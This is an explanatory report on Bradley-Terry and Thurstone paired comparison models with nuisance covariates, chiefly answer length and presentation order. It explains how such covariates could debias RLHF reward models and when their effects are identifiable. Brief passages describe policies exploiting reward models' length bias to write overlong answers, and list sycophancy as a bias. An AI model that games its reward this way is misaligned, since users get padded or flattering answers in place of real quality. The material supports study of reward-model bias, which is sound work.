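# Paired comparison models with nuisance covariates for debiasing learned reward functions

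## What does a reward model learn from paired comparisons, and what is a nuisance attribute?

A paired comparison model is a statistical model that estimates a score for each item from a record of choices between two items at a time. Psychologists devised the first ones to measure impressions that have no physical unit, and statisticians have since applied them to chess players, college sports teams, wines and academic journals. Companies that build AI chatbots now use them to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to judgments about which of two answers is better. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

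Judges also respond to things other than merit. An answer may win more often than its content deserves because it is longer, has bold headings, or appears on the left of the screen, and a reward model fitted to the judges' choices learns these preferences too. An old statistical remedy is to measure the unwanted influence and add it to the model as an extra variable, called a covariate, so that its effect is estimated separately. This works only if the influence can be separated from merit in the data, and it is not obvious that paired comparisons make this possible.

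### From two answers to a trained chatbot

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual process. A language model that already follows instructions writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. Human annotators often mark their choice on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-point version has a tie in the middle, while an eight-point version that Anthropic used in early work has no tie option. Most developers then discard the finer grades and keep only the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the answer was judged better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong.

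The judge can also be a language model, called an LLM judge, which receives the question, the two answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict. A well-known set of instructions, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to avoid position biases and ignore the length of the answers, so its designers evidently expected both problems. LLM judges are appealing because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one from a language model less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. Bias is the worse problem here because noise averages out as comparisons accumulate and bias does not.

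The reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer together. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. The model can lower the loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict which answer was chosen, even if that feature has nothing to do with accuracy or helpfulness.

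The last step trains the chatbot, which the field calls the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In full, the algorithm maximises

average r − β · KL(policy, starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. Developers include the penalty because the reward is a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimisation tends to find the places where the two part company. If r rises a little with every extra paragraph, then writing more paragraphs is an easy way to earn reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which gathers published evidence on such flaws, reports that longer answers are systematically over-represented among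 the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that policies have gone on to write answers longer than anything typical of their training data.

RLHF is no longer the only method for this kind of training. For mathematics and code, developers now often reward results that are verifiably correct instead of results that people prefer. Other methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the chosen and rejected pairs. These methods still have the problem because they learn from the same preferences.

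### The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models

The loss above comes from a model much older than chatbots. Give each item a number θ, its quality. The Bradley-Terry model states that

P(a beats b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b)

An equivalent form gives each item a positive strength, p = e^θ, and sets the chance that a beats b at p_a/(p_a + p_b). The unit of θ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of winning. A gap of 1 logit gives the higher-rated item a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of zero means even odds. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 to rate chess players in tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them.

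The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had reached a close relative by another road in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* he imagined an observer comparing specimens of handwriting for excellence. Each specimen sets off some reaction in the observer, which he called the "discriminal process" and declined to describe further, since whether it was psychical, neural or chemical made no difference to the law. The reaction varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose that the impression an item makes equals its quality plus random error, and that the observer prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

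P(a beats b) = Φ(θ_a − θ_b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and the unit of θ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that arises when one takes the largest of many random quantities, the same reasoning yields the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, retell a psychological gloss on this: an observer whose impression is the average of many small stimuli follows Thurstone's model, and one whose impression is the strongest single stimulus follows Bradley and Terry's.

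The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models differ almost only in their link function, the curve that converts a quality gap into a probability, and the choice of link matters little. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B, and B to C, in 73 of 100 comparisons each. Under Bradley-Terry, each gap is ln(73/27) = 0.99 logits. These gaps add, so A leads C by 1.99 logits and should beat it 88% of the time. Under Thurstone, each gap is 0.61 units, so A leads C by 1.23 and should beat it Φ(1.23) = 89% of the time.

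| Comparison | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| A against B (observed) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| A against C | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| A against D | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| A against E | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Distinguishing a one-point difference from chance would take roughly four thousand comparisons of A with C. The models disagree more about rare upsets (E beats A 1.8% of the time in one and 0.7% in the other), but few datasets contain enough such mismatches to show which model is more accurate. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that in practice the fitted models are usually very similar. Choosing one over the other will not correct a reward model's preference for long answers.

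Both formulas depend only on the difference θ_a − θ_b, so adding 5 to every quality leaves each probability unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical theory, gives the two usual conventions for fixing this constant, which are to make the qualities sum to zero or to set one chosen item's quality to zero. In a reward model, a different constant can be added for each prompt, because both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt. The network could add 50 points to every answer about cookery and nothing to answers about law without changing any predicted choice. A reward of 3.2 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

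The models also rank all items in a single order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, so no set of qualities can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors pattern.

### What gets a parameter

This report has used "item" loosely so far. What counts as an item differs between applications, and this matters a good deal for what a covariate can do.

The most literal reading gives every answer its own θ. This works when each item is compared with many others, as when examiners repeatedly compare the same set of school essays. In chatbot preference data, however, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. N answers therefore come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N. If an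 answer wins its only comparison, raising its θ always improves the fit, so the estimate goes to infinity. Even good estimates could not be used to score an answer that nobody had judged yet.

A leaderboard gives each system one θ and treats all of that system's answers as its matches. In Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the best-known case, visitors put a question to two language models and vote for the better reply. The data that Sun and colleagues cite cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. The classical theory applies well here, and a system's θ summarises its performance over the prompts that visitors happened to submit.

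A reward model is a neural network that computes a score from the words of a text. Its weights are shared across all texts, so no answer or system has a parameter of its own. Springall took the first step in this direction in 1973 by writing an item's quality as a weighted sum of its measured features. A network replaces the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, and it can score an answer that no judge has seen. Fang and colleagues treat the reward model as the special case of a model with covariates in which the item's own parameter is zero and the score depends only on the features. A leaderboard model can include a quality parameter for each system and a separate effect of length. In a reward model, the score and the length are both functions of the text, and no particular weight represents length, so one cannot remove its effect by setting a single weight to zero.

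### Nuisance attributes

A nuisance attribute is a feature that affects judgments but is not meant to count as quality. Sun and colleagues explain the randomness in annotation by assuming that every answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between an annotator's biases for two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under those assumptions, the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the personal biases act as noise that averages out. A taste that most annotators share breaks the assumptions. Suppose two answers are equally good and judges pick the longer one 60% of the time. The model cannot infer the reason from these choices, so it gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(60/40), about 0.41 logits. The fitted scores therefore measure apparent quality, which is quality plus the effect of anything else the judges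 respond to.

Some of these attributes are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, exclamation marks for the "Sure!" style of reply, and double asterisks for bold text. Others, such as verbosity, require reading the response. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists verbosity, meaning needless detail or repetition, separately from length, and also includes formatting and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Deciding which details are needless requires a judgment about content, and that judgment is already partly about quality.

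For modelling, the most important distinction is whether an attribute belongs to the answer or to the comparison. Length is an item-level covariate because an answer has the same length in every comparison. Presentation order is a comparison-level covariate because it can change while the two answers stay the same. Home advantage in football and playing white in chess are also comparison-level covariates. An experimenter can swap the order of two answers and see how the votes change, but can't swap their lengths without rewriting them.

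The classification depends on what the items are. On a leaderboard, each item is a system, which may write 80 words for one prompt and 600 for the next. Length then varies from match to match for the same system, much as home advantage does for a sports team. The statistician can use this variation, which is absent in a model with one parameter per answer.

Whether length is a nuisance depends on what the score is for. Length should count in full when the score is used to forecast which reply visitors will vote for, because it affects the votes. It should not matter when choosing among solutions to an arithmetic problem. Requests for a thorough explanation fall between these cases, because some of the extra words are what the user asked for.

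Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied length bias in a setting where length is easy to separate from correctness. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they produced a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They required only that, with correctness held fixed, length should not change how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the incorrect one. All five reward models they tested failed this standard, but in different directions. An older model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones at ordinary lengths, yet it preferred the padded correct answers to the incorrect ones at a high rate because it favored length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, erred the other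 way and often scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

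## How do the models include covariates and presentation order?

In the plain Bradley-Terry model, everything that helps an answer win ends up in θ. To keep length and screen position out of it, the statistician gives each a term of its own. Suppose a judge sees answer a first and answer b second. The difference in quality contributes θ_a − θ_b. Length contributes c(x_a − x_b), where x is an answer's length in hundreds of words and the bias coefficient c is the number of logits that each extra hundred words buys. Coming first contributes the position effect κ. The full model is

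logit P(a beats b, a shown first) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

If b comes first, the last term is −κ. The quality and length terms add up to the difference in apparent quality, where an item's apparent quality is φ = θ + cx. A Thurstone version keeps the right-hand side but replaces the logit with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

Every term must change sign when a and b trade places, because if a has a 70% chance against b, then b has a 30% chance against a. A variable with the same value for both answers, such as the difficulty of the prompt, therefore cancels out. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the R package BradleyTerry2, gives the example of rain during a match, which is the same for both teams.

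### One row per comparison

The model is an ordinary logistic regression in which the outcome is a win or a loss. The log-odds of a win are a weighted sum of numbers describing the comparison, with unknown weights. Each comparison's numbers form one row of the design matrix. For example, three answers A, B and C might have 300, 100 and 200 words.

| Comparison | θ_A | θ_B | θ_C | c | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
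| A against B, A first | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A against B, B first | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B against C, B first | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

To get the logit, multiply each entry by the parameter at the head of its column and add up the row. If A's quality exceeds B's by 0.4, c is 0.2 and κ is 0.6, the top row gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4, so A wins 80% of the time. With B first the sum is 0.2 and A wins 55%. Standard software does the fitting once the analyst has set one of the qualities to zero. (The θ columns determine every entry in the c column here, so it is doubtful whether these data could recover c.)

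The κ column needs some care. If the analyst always writes the first-shown answer on the left, the column is all ones and κ is simply the intercept of the regression. If the data instead list the winner on the left, someone has to fill in the column from a record of what the judge saw, and a dataset that keeps only a chosen and a rejected answer has no such record. Where the record exists, the same term fits into the loss of a reward model:

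loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected ± κ)

with a plus sign if the judge saw the chosen answer first. Training then adjusts κ along with the network's weights, and the developer leaves it out when scoring new answers.

### Features in place of quality, or alongside it

The earliest use of item features did not treat them as a nuisance at all. Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, wanted to fit response surfaces, formulas that predict an outcome from the settings of an experiment, when the outcome is somebody's subjective response. His example came from food testing. His weighted sum of features takes the place of each item's free quality:

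θ_i = β_1 x_i1 + β_2 x_i2 + … + β_P x_iP

The θ columns then disappear from the design matrix, leaving only differences in features. The number of parameters depends on the number of features, not the number of items. Sun and colleagues point out that sports analysts rate new teams this way, using covariates such as the squad's make-up or funding.

A drawback of scoring items by their features is that two items with the same features must get the same score. Cattelan's (2012) review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna chose between pairs of six European universities for a semester abroad. With a free parameter for each university, Paris scores 0.56 and Barcelona 0.33 on a Thurstone scale that sets Stockholm to zero. Cattelan also fits a model that describes each university by its specialism and by whether it is in a Latin country. Paris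 and Barcelona both specialise in management and are both in Latin countries, so the model gives them the same score for a student who speaks neither French nor Spanish. In the survey, 157 students preferred Paris and 109 preferred Barcelona. Language skills may account for part of that gap, but the model cannot represent any other advantage that Paris may have.

The alternative is to keep a free θ for every item and add the features to it, as in the equation at the start of this section. This changes what the length coefficient means. When length replaces θ, the coefficient measures how much more often longer answers win for any reason, including merit, since thorough answers tend to be long. When the model includes both length and a free θ, c is meant to measure the effect of length between answers of equal quality, and θ to measure quality with length held equal. The coefficient is a measure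 of bias only in this second model, and comparisons alone may not be enough to determine its value.

BradleyTerry2 offers an intermediate model that predicts each item's ability from features and adds a leftover term U_i, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The guide's example is a set of fights between male Augrabies flat lizards, with body length as the only feature. Each extra unit of length adds 0.21 logits to ability, with a standard error of 0.12, and the leftovers have a standard deviation of 1.13 logits. A lizard one standard deviation better than its length predicts would beat an average lizard of the same length 76% of the time, so length explains rather little about who wins. Including the leftovers also gives larger and more realistic standard errors than those in a published analysis of the same lizards.

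The method assumes that the leftovers U_i are unrelated to the features, so U_i may not measure quality with the nuisance attribute removed. For chatbot answers, reading U_i that way means assuming that longer answers are on average no better than short ones. If they are better, the length coefficient absorbs the difference and U_i undervalues them.

### Presentation order

Statisticians tried two ways of giving the first item an advantage. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes both. Beaver and Gokhale's model of 1975 adds a bonus to the strength of the first item and takes it away from the second, leaving their total unchanged. With strengths of 0.30 and 0.10 and a bonus of 0.15, a strong item shown first would win with probability 0.45/0.40, or 112%, so the model has to restrict the size of the bonus. Bradley called this awkward and preferred to multiply. Butler and Whelan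 (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the multiplicative form that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977:

P(a beats b, a shown first) = γp_a / (γp_a + p_b)

where p = e^θ is an item's strength. Any positive γ gives a valid probability. Taking log-odds turns the multiplication into addition, so the logit is θ_a − θ_b + ln γ, and ln γ is κ.

Suppose two answers are equally long, a is better by 0.4 logits, and κ is 0.6.

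| | Logit | a wins |
|---|---|---|
| a shown first | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 73% |
| b shown first | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 45% |

Showing the pair in both orders separates the difference in quality from the position effect. Half the sum of the two logits, (1.0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, is the difference in quality, and half their difference, (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, is the position effect. The second row alone would wrongly suggest that b was the better answer.

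Many experimenters skip the model, show each order equally often and pool the votes. In this example a then wins 59% of the time, which corresponds to 0.37 logits. The estimate is slightly too small because the curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens towards its ends. Bradley noted more generally in 1982 that neither model of order effects implies that balancing the orders is exactly right. The shrinkage grows with κ. If κ were 2, pooling would turn the same 0.4 into 0.17. Pooling equal numbers of votes from the two orders never reverses a pair, so a would still be ahead, but the estimated margin would be too small.

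The baseball data in the BradleyTerry2 guide show the same thing on a small scale. Seven teams all played one another both at home and away. The estimated home advantage is 0.30 logits, which gives a home team a 57.5% chance of beating an equal opponent. Leaving out the home term reduces every other team's estimated lead over Baltimore, the weakest team, by only 2 or 3%, because the schedule largely balanced home and away games. Milwaukee's lead, for example, falls from 1.62 logits to 1.58.

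Published values of the position effect are not always on the same scale. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes the term for playing white at chess as α/2, so his α is twice κ and measures the full difference between playing black and playing white.

### What a single κ assumes

A constant κ changes the probability of winning more when the two answers are closer in quality. With κ at 0.6, moving an answer from second place to first raises its chance of winning from 35% to 65% against an equal answer, but only from 92% to 97% against one that is 3 logits worse. This seems reasonable, since order ought to matter most when the judge can hardly choose. The stronger assumption is that κ is the same for every pair, prompt and judge. Two short answers that fit on one screen get the same κ as two long ones that the judge has to scroll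 through.

A model can give every pair its own position effect, and Bradley suggests a test of whether doing so improves the fit by more than chance would. This requires many parameters, since 20 items make 190 pairs. Butler and Whelan describe a smaller model that gives each team one strength at home and another on the road, which only doubles the number of parameters. They remark that a single home effect is often consistent with the data, though sometimes only because there are too few games to show otherwise.

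An interaction is usually more economical. The analyst multiplies the order column by some quantity that is the same for both answers, which preserves the rule about changing sign. If position matters more when there is more to read, for instance, κ could depend on the combined length of the pair:

κ = κ_0 + κ_1(x_a + x_b)

With κ_0 = 0.2 and κ_1 = 0.1, the position effect is 0.4 logits for two 100-word answers and 1.2 logits for two 500-word answers. Glickman similarly lets the advantage of playing white in chess grow with the average strength of the two players, assuming that stronger players benefit more from it.

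### Covariates of the judge

A judge's traits can affect the comparison only by changing how much the judge values some feature of the items. A trait entered by itself, such as age in Cattelan's example, would add the same amount to both items' scores and cancel. Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser modeled these effects in 1998 with the survey of Viennese students, pairing each student's languages with the places where people speak them. In Cattelan's version of the analysis, knowing French adds 0.65 to the score of Paris. A management student who knows English and French chooses Paris over London with probability 41% and has no preference with probability 13%. If the student knows English but not French, the probability of choosing Paris is 19%.

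For chatbot answers, the effect of length may depend on the judge's expertise. Suppose an extra hundred words adds 0.3 logits to an answer's score when the judge is a layperson and 0.1 when the judge is an expert. A model with a single c would estimate a value in between, which would change if the company hired a different mix of annotators. Adding a column equal to x_a − x_b when the judge is an expert and zero otherwise lets the regression estimate the two effects separately. This accounts for differences in taste between groups of annotators, but a taste for length that all the judges share still goes into c, or into θ if the model leaves out length.

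A dataset can also act as the "judge". *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets and treats each dataset as a contest in which the algorithm with the better accuracy score wins. Traits of the dataset, such as how sparse it is, serve as covariates, like the students' languages. They let the model predict a ranking for a new dataset before anyone has run the algorithms on it.

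### Many items at once

Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, puts length, order and the rest into one general term:

logit P(a beats b) = θ_a − θ_b + z·γ

Here z is a list of covariates for that comparison of a and b, and γ is the list of their coefficients. The difference x_a − x_b can be one entry in z, and presentation order, coded as 1 or −1, can be another. Since z can change from one comparison to the next, a leaderboard can use the lengths of the two replies that the voter saw. Fang and colleagues call such covariates dynamic and include positional bias among them.

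Each new item adds a parameter, but the usual theory of logistic regression requires few parameters relative to the amount of data. Yan proves that the estimates of both θ and γ still approach the true values as the number of items grows, even if each pair is compared only a fixed number of times, provided that the covariates vary in ways the item columns cannot reproduce. He also simulated the effect of ignoring the covariate, with every pair compared once and the lower-numbered item always having the advantage. The plain Bradley-Terry model's largest error in θ rose quickly with the size of the advantage, and adding more items did not reduce it. With the covariate included, the error hardly depended on the size of the advantage.

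That schedule is about as uneven as possible, since the first item had the advantage in every comparison and the last item in none. The baseball teams took turns at home, and their estimated leads shrank by only 2 or 3% when the model omitted the order term. How much the order term matters for the ranking therefore depends mostly on how evenly the schedule spreads the advantage.

Yan's result extends to sparser data in which each item is compared with only some of the others, but the number of opponents per item must still grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of items. Leaderboards easily satisfy this condition, but preference data in which each answer is compared with only one other do not.

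## Which effects can comparisons identify?

More comparisons per answer would solve the sparsity of preference data. But if each answer has its own quality parameter, no number of comparisons can determine the bias coefficient c for an attribute that never changes, such as the answer's length. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value, so c is not identifiable in this model. The position effect κ usually is.

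### The flat direction

The full model from the previous section is

logit P(a beats b, a shown first) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Choose any number δ. Add δx_i to the quality of every answer i, and subtract δ from c. The right-hand side becomes

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ

The new qualities add δ(x_a − x_b) to the logit and the new coefficient subtracts the same amount, so the logit is unchanged for every pair, in either order, and for any δ. A joint change of parameters like this one, which leaves the probability of every possible outcome unchanged, is called a flat direction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, conclude from this that comparisons determine only κ and, up to the usual constant, the apparent quality φ = θ + cx. The proof does not use the logistic curve, so it also covers the Thurstone version. It covers nonlinear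 effects too. If the effect of length levels off after 500 words, for example, x can be replaced with the appropriate function of length and the terms still cancel.

In this example, answers A, B and C have true qualities 1.0, 0.5 and 0. A is short (x = 0), B and C are long (x = 1), and the judges' preference for length adds c = 0.8 logits to the apparent quality of a long answer. The apparent qualities are therefore 1.0, 1.3 and 0.8. The table gives the truth and two alternative explanations of the same judgments, leaving out position.

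| Account | c | θ_A | θ_B | θ_C | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 43% | 55% | 62% |
| No length bias | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 43% | 55% | 62% |
| Bias against length | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 43% | 55% | 62% |

Answer A is best in the first account, second-best in the second and worst in the third. All three accounts predict exactly the same win rates, so no one can tell from the votes alone which is right. The plain Bradley-Terry model returns the second account, and extra votes only reduce the uncertainty in its estimate that B is better than A. Xu and colleagues give the general rule that a worse answer ranks above a better one whenever its advantage from the nuisance attribute exceeds its deficit in quality. In the first account, B gains 0.8 from its length and is 0.5 worse in quality.

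B leads C by 0.5 in every row because both are long, so the comparisons identify differences in quality among answers of equal length. A's lead over C is 0.2 + c. If we assume that judges do not dislike length, we can conclude that A is better than C without knowing c, since A won despite being shorter. We cannot do the same for A and B, because the longer answer won. A's lead over B is c − 0.3, which is positive only if c is above 0.3.

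### The same result in the design matrix

The data in the previous section, which compare answers of 300, 100 and 200 words, cannot recover c. The c column of the design matrix equals three times the θ_A column plus the θ_B column plus twice the θ_C column. In the first row that gives 3 − 1 = 2, and in the third 1 − 2 = −1, as in the table. A regression cannot assign separate weights to a column and to an exact combination of other columns. More comparisons of these answers would not help, because each new row would follow the same rule.

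Xu and colleagues checked this on sets of 30 items. The matrix had 32 columns (30 qualities, c and κ), but its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, was only 30. One missing dimension is the constant that can be added to every quality, and the other is the flat direction. They do not present the result as new, since econometricians and psychometricians have long known versions of it. They object that people who correct LLM judges for length still report c as though they had measured it.

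Adding fixed attributes to a model with free qualities does not change the maximum likelihood. Standard criteria such as AIC and BIC reward fit and penalize each extra parameter, so they will always prefer the model without the attributes, as Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*. This preference is not evidence that the judges are unbiased, because it would be the same however large c was.

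### Choosing c by convention

Adding a rule can still give a single number for c. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, require the items' intrinsic scores to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with every covariate. This rule makes the estimate unique, and they derive its error and distribution. Dong and colleagues show that using the rule amounts to fitting the plain model first and then regressing the fitted scores on the covariates.

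In the three-answer example, the short answer has an apparent quality of 1.0 and the two long ones average 1.05. The rule therefore sets c to 0.05, when the truth is 0.8, and it still ranks B above A. What went wrong is that the long answers really were worse, by 0.75 on average, and the rule assumes that they were not. In general the estimate is

estimated c = true c + slope of true quality on length

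With a true slope of −0.75, this gives 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05. If long answers are better on average, the error is in the opposite direction, as it is with the leftover terms in BradleyTerry2. A Bayesian prior on c similarly resolves the question by assumption.

### Presentation order

κ escapes the problem because order is not a property of the answer. As the worked example in the previous section showed, judging a pair in both orders separates κ from the difference in quality. Randomising the order from pair to pair also works, provided the comparisons form enough loops (A with B, B with C, C with A). Without loops, each new comparison brings in a new answer whose free quality can absorb any position effect.

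Suppose an evaluator compares several new systems with an old one and always shows the old one second. Every logit is then θ_new − θ_old + κ, where κ is the position effect. Lowering θ_old by κ and setting the position effect to zero leaves every logit unchanged, so the evaluator cannot tell from the votes whether the new systems are better or merely come first. The new systems can still be ranked against each other, since they all had the same advantage.

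A fixed order does not always have this effect. Suppose three equally good answers are always shown as A before B, B before C, and A before C, with κ = 0.6. The first answer wins 65% of the time in each pair. If there were no position effect, A would lead B by 0.6 and B would lead C by 0.6, so A would beat C 77% of the time. The observed 65% rules this out. That is how Yan could recover the effect in a simulation where the lower-numbered item always had the advantage. But this inference assumes that quality gaps add up exactly as they do in the model. Showing each pair in both orders avoids that assumption.

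### Length on a leaderboard

On a leaderboard θ belongs to a system, and a system's replies vary in length. Suppose voters see many matches with these lengths:

| Match | Words | Difference, in hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 300 and 100 | 2.0 |
| B against C | 250 and 200 | 0.5 |
| C against A | 200 and 400 | −2.0 |

The three logits around the triangle sum to 0.5c, because each system's quality enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels. If the sum estimated from the votes is 0.1, c is 0.2. If each system's length is fixed, the length differences around any loop add up to zero, so c drops out of the sum. Dong and colleagues prove that triangles like the first one are enough to identify the coefficients, provided there is one for each covariate, the set of comparisons is connected, and the triangles do not all carry the same information.

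Yan states the general condition for n + 1 systems, one of which has its quality set to zero, and p covariates. Let X be the matrix of the n remaining quality columns and Z the matrix of covariate columns. The parameters are identifiable if

rank(X, Z) = n + p

which means that no column is a combination of the others. When the covariate is a fixed attribute, subtracting from Z everything that X can reproduce leaves a matrix of zeros. Dong and colleagues count n systems in all and write the condition as n + d − 1, with d covariates. They prove that it is necessary as well as sufficient, and split it into three requirements. A chain of comparisons must link all the systems, the covariates must not duplicate one another, and no combination of covariates may be reproducible by giving each system a fixed score.

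The third requirement can fail even for a covariate that changes in every match. For example, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* that the age gap between two tennis players never changes. A linear effect of age therefore acts as another fixed attribute, and the comparisons cannot identify it. An effect that rises to a peak and then falls does not have this problem, because the same five-year gap helps the older player at 20 and hurts them at 35. The same problem could arise with chatbots. If system A always wrote exactly 100 words more than system B, even though both wrote more when the prompt asked for detail, the difference would be constant and the comparisons could not identify c.

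The rank condition determines whether the effects can be identified, but it does not guarantee precise estimates. In the triangle above, c is the sum of the logits divided by 0.5, so its sampling error is twice that of the sum. If the differences had added up to 0.05, its error would be twenty times that of the sum.

### Why an identifiable c may not measure bias

The rank condition determines what the model can estimate, but it does not establish that c is the causal effect of length on voters. A system may write more than its opponent about tax law because it knows more about the subject. Its longer replies then win partly on merit, and c includes the effect of that knowledge. If voters' preference for length itself adds 0.1 logits per hundred extra words, and those words usually come with better content that adds another 0.2, the estimate of c will be about 0.3. Subtracting all of this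 penalises systems for being informative. More votes of the same kind would not separate the two effects. Separating them would require varying length while holding content fixed, for instance by showing voters terse and verbose versions of the same answer.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest how much the link between length and quality varies. They had GPT-4o-mini judge LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs with human labels. In one adversarial subset, it preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while the human labels favoured the longer one in only 13%. In the subset of natural pairs, the figures were 55% and 56%, so the effect of length there was mostly legitimate. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the model found from 52% to 43%. I see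 no reason why leaderboard prompts would be free of this mixture of legitimate and spurious length effects, although these data were not leaderboard votes.

Adjusting a leaderboard for length also assumes that differences between systems' average lengths affect votes at the same rate as length variation within each system. This assumption cannot be tested with the votes. The regression estimates the length coefficient c from how voters react when the same system writes more or less than usual. Suppose c is 0.2 logits per 100 words, A averages 400 words, and B averages 200. The adjustment then takes 0.4 logits off A's lead. A separate coefficient for average length would be unidentifiable because average length is a fixed attribute of each system, so its effect cannot be separated from the system's strength.

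### Curved effects and long lists of covariates

Luo and colleagues replace the straight-line term with a neural network f, so that a system's score in a match is its own quality plus f of the covariates. They prove that both parts are identifiable if a chain of comparisons links the systems, f is continuous and averages zero, and the covariates vary independently across comparisons and cover their whole range. Their proof also assumes that every competitor has the same distribution of covariates, though they describe this as a simplification. Real chatbots differ in their typical response lengths, and coverage matters more for a flexible f than for a straight line. If one system always writes at least 300 words and another always writes at most 200, the data contain no direct comparison of the two at the same length.

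A developer might also want to adjust for hundreds of stylistic features. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, note that the rank condition fails once the covariates outnumber the comparisons. To restore identifiability, they assume that at most d₀ of the covariates have any effect. The condition then becomes that any 2d₀ covariate columns are linearly independent after subtracting whatever the quality columns can reproduce. The number is 2d₀ because two solutions with d₀ active covariates each can differ in up to 2d₀ covariate coefficients.

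This assumption does not make the effect of a fixed answer's length identifiable. The length column is zero after the subtraction, and a set of columns that includes a zero column is never linearly independent. A single fixed attribute on the list therefore violates the condition, however few covariates matter.

### Neural reward models

A reward model has no free parameter for each answer, which might seem to remove the problem, but a flexible network can absorb the effect of length just as free parameters do. Suppose a developer gives length an explicit term. For a prompt q and an answer y, the reward is

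r(q, y) + c · length(y)

where r is the network's output. Replace r by r + δ · length(y) and c by c − δ. The total reward of every answer is the same as before, and so is the training loss. The flat direction exists whenever the network can represent r + δ · length as well as r. If it can represent length only approximately, the loss changes slightly along this direction, and the data then favour one split over another for reasons that have nothing to do with quality.

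The preference data determine only the total effect of length, and the architecture and regularisation determine how that total is split between the network and c. Suppose one of the network's internal features equals ten times the length and has weight w, so that the total effect of length is 10w + c, and suppose a total of 0.4 fits the data best. If both weights start at zero and gradient descent uses the same learning rate for each, w grows ten times as fast as c, and each unit of w adds ten times as much to the total. The network therefore ends up with 0.396 of the effect and c with 0.004. A developer who then deleted the length term would remove only 1% of the effect of length on the reward. If the internal feature were a tenth of the length instead, c would account for 99% of the effect. A penalty on squared weights produces the same two splits.

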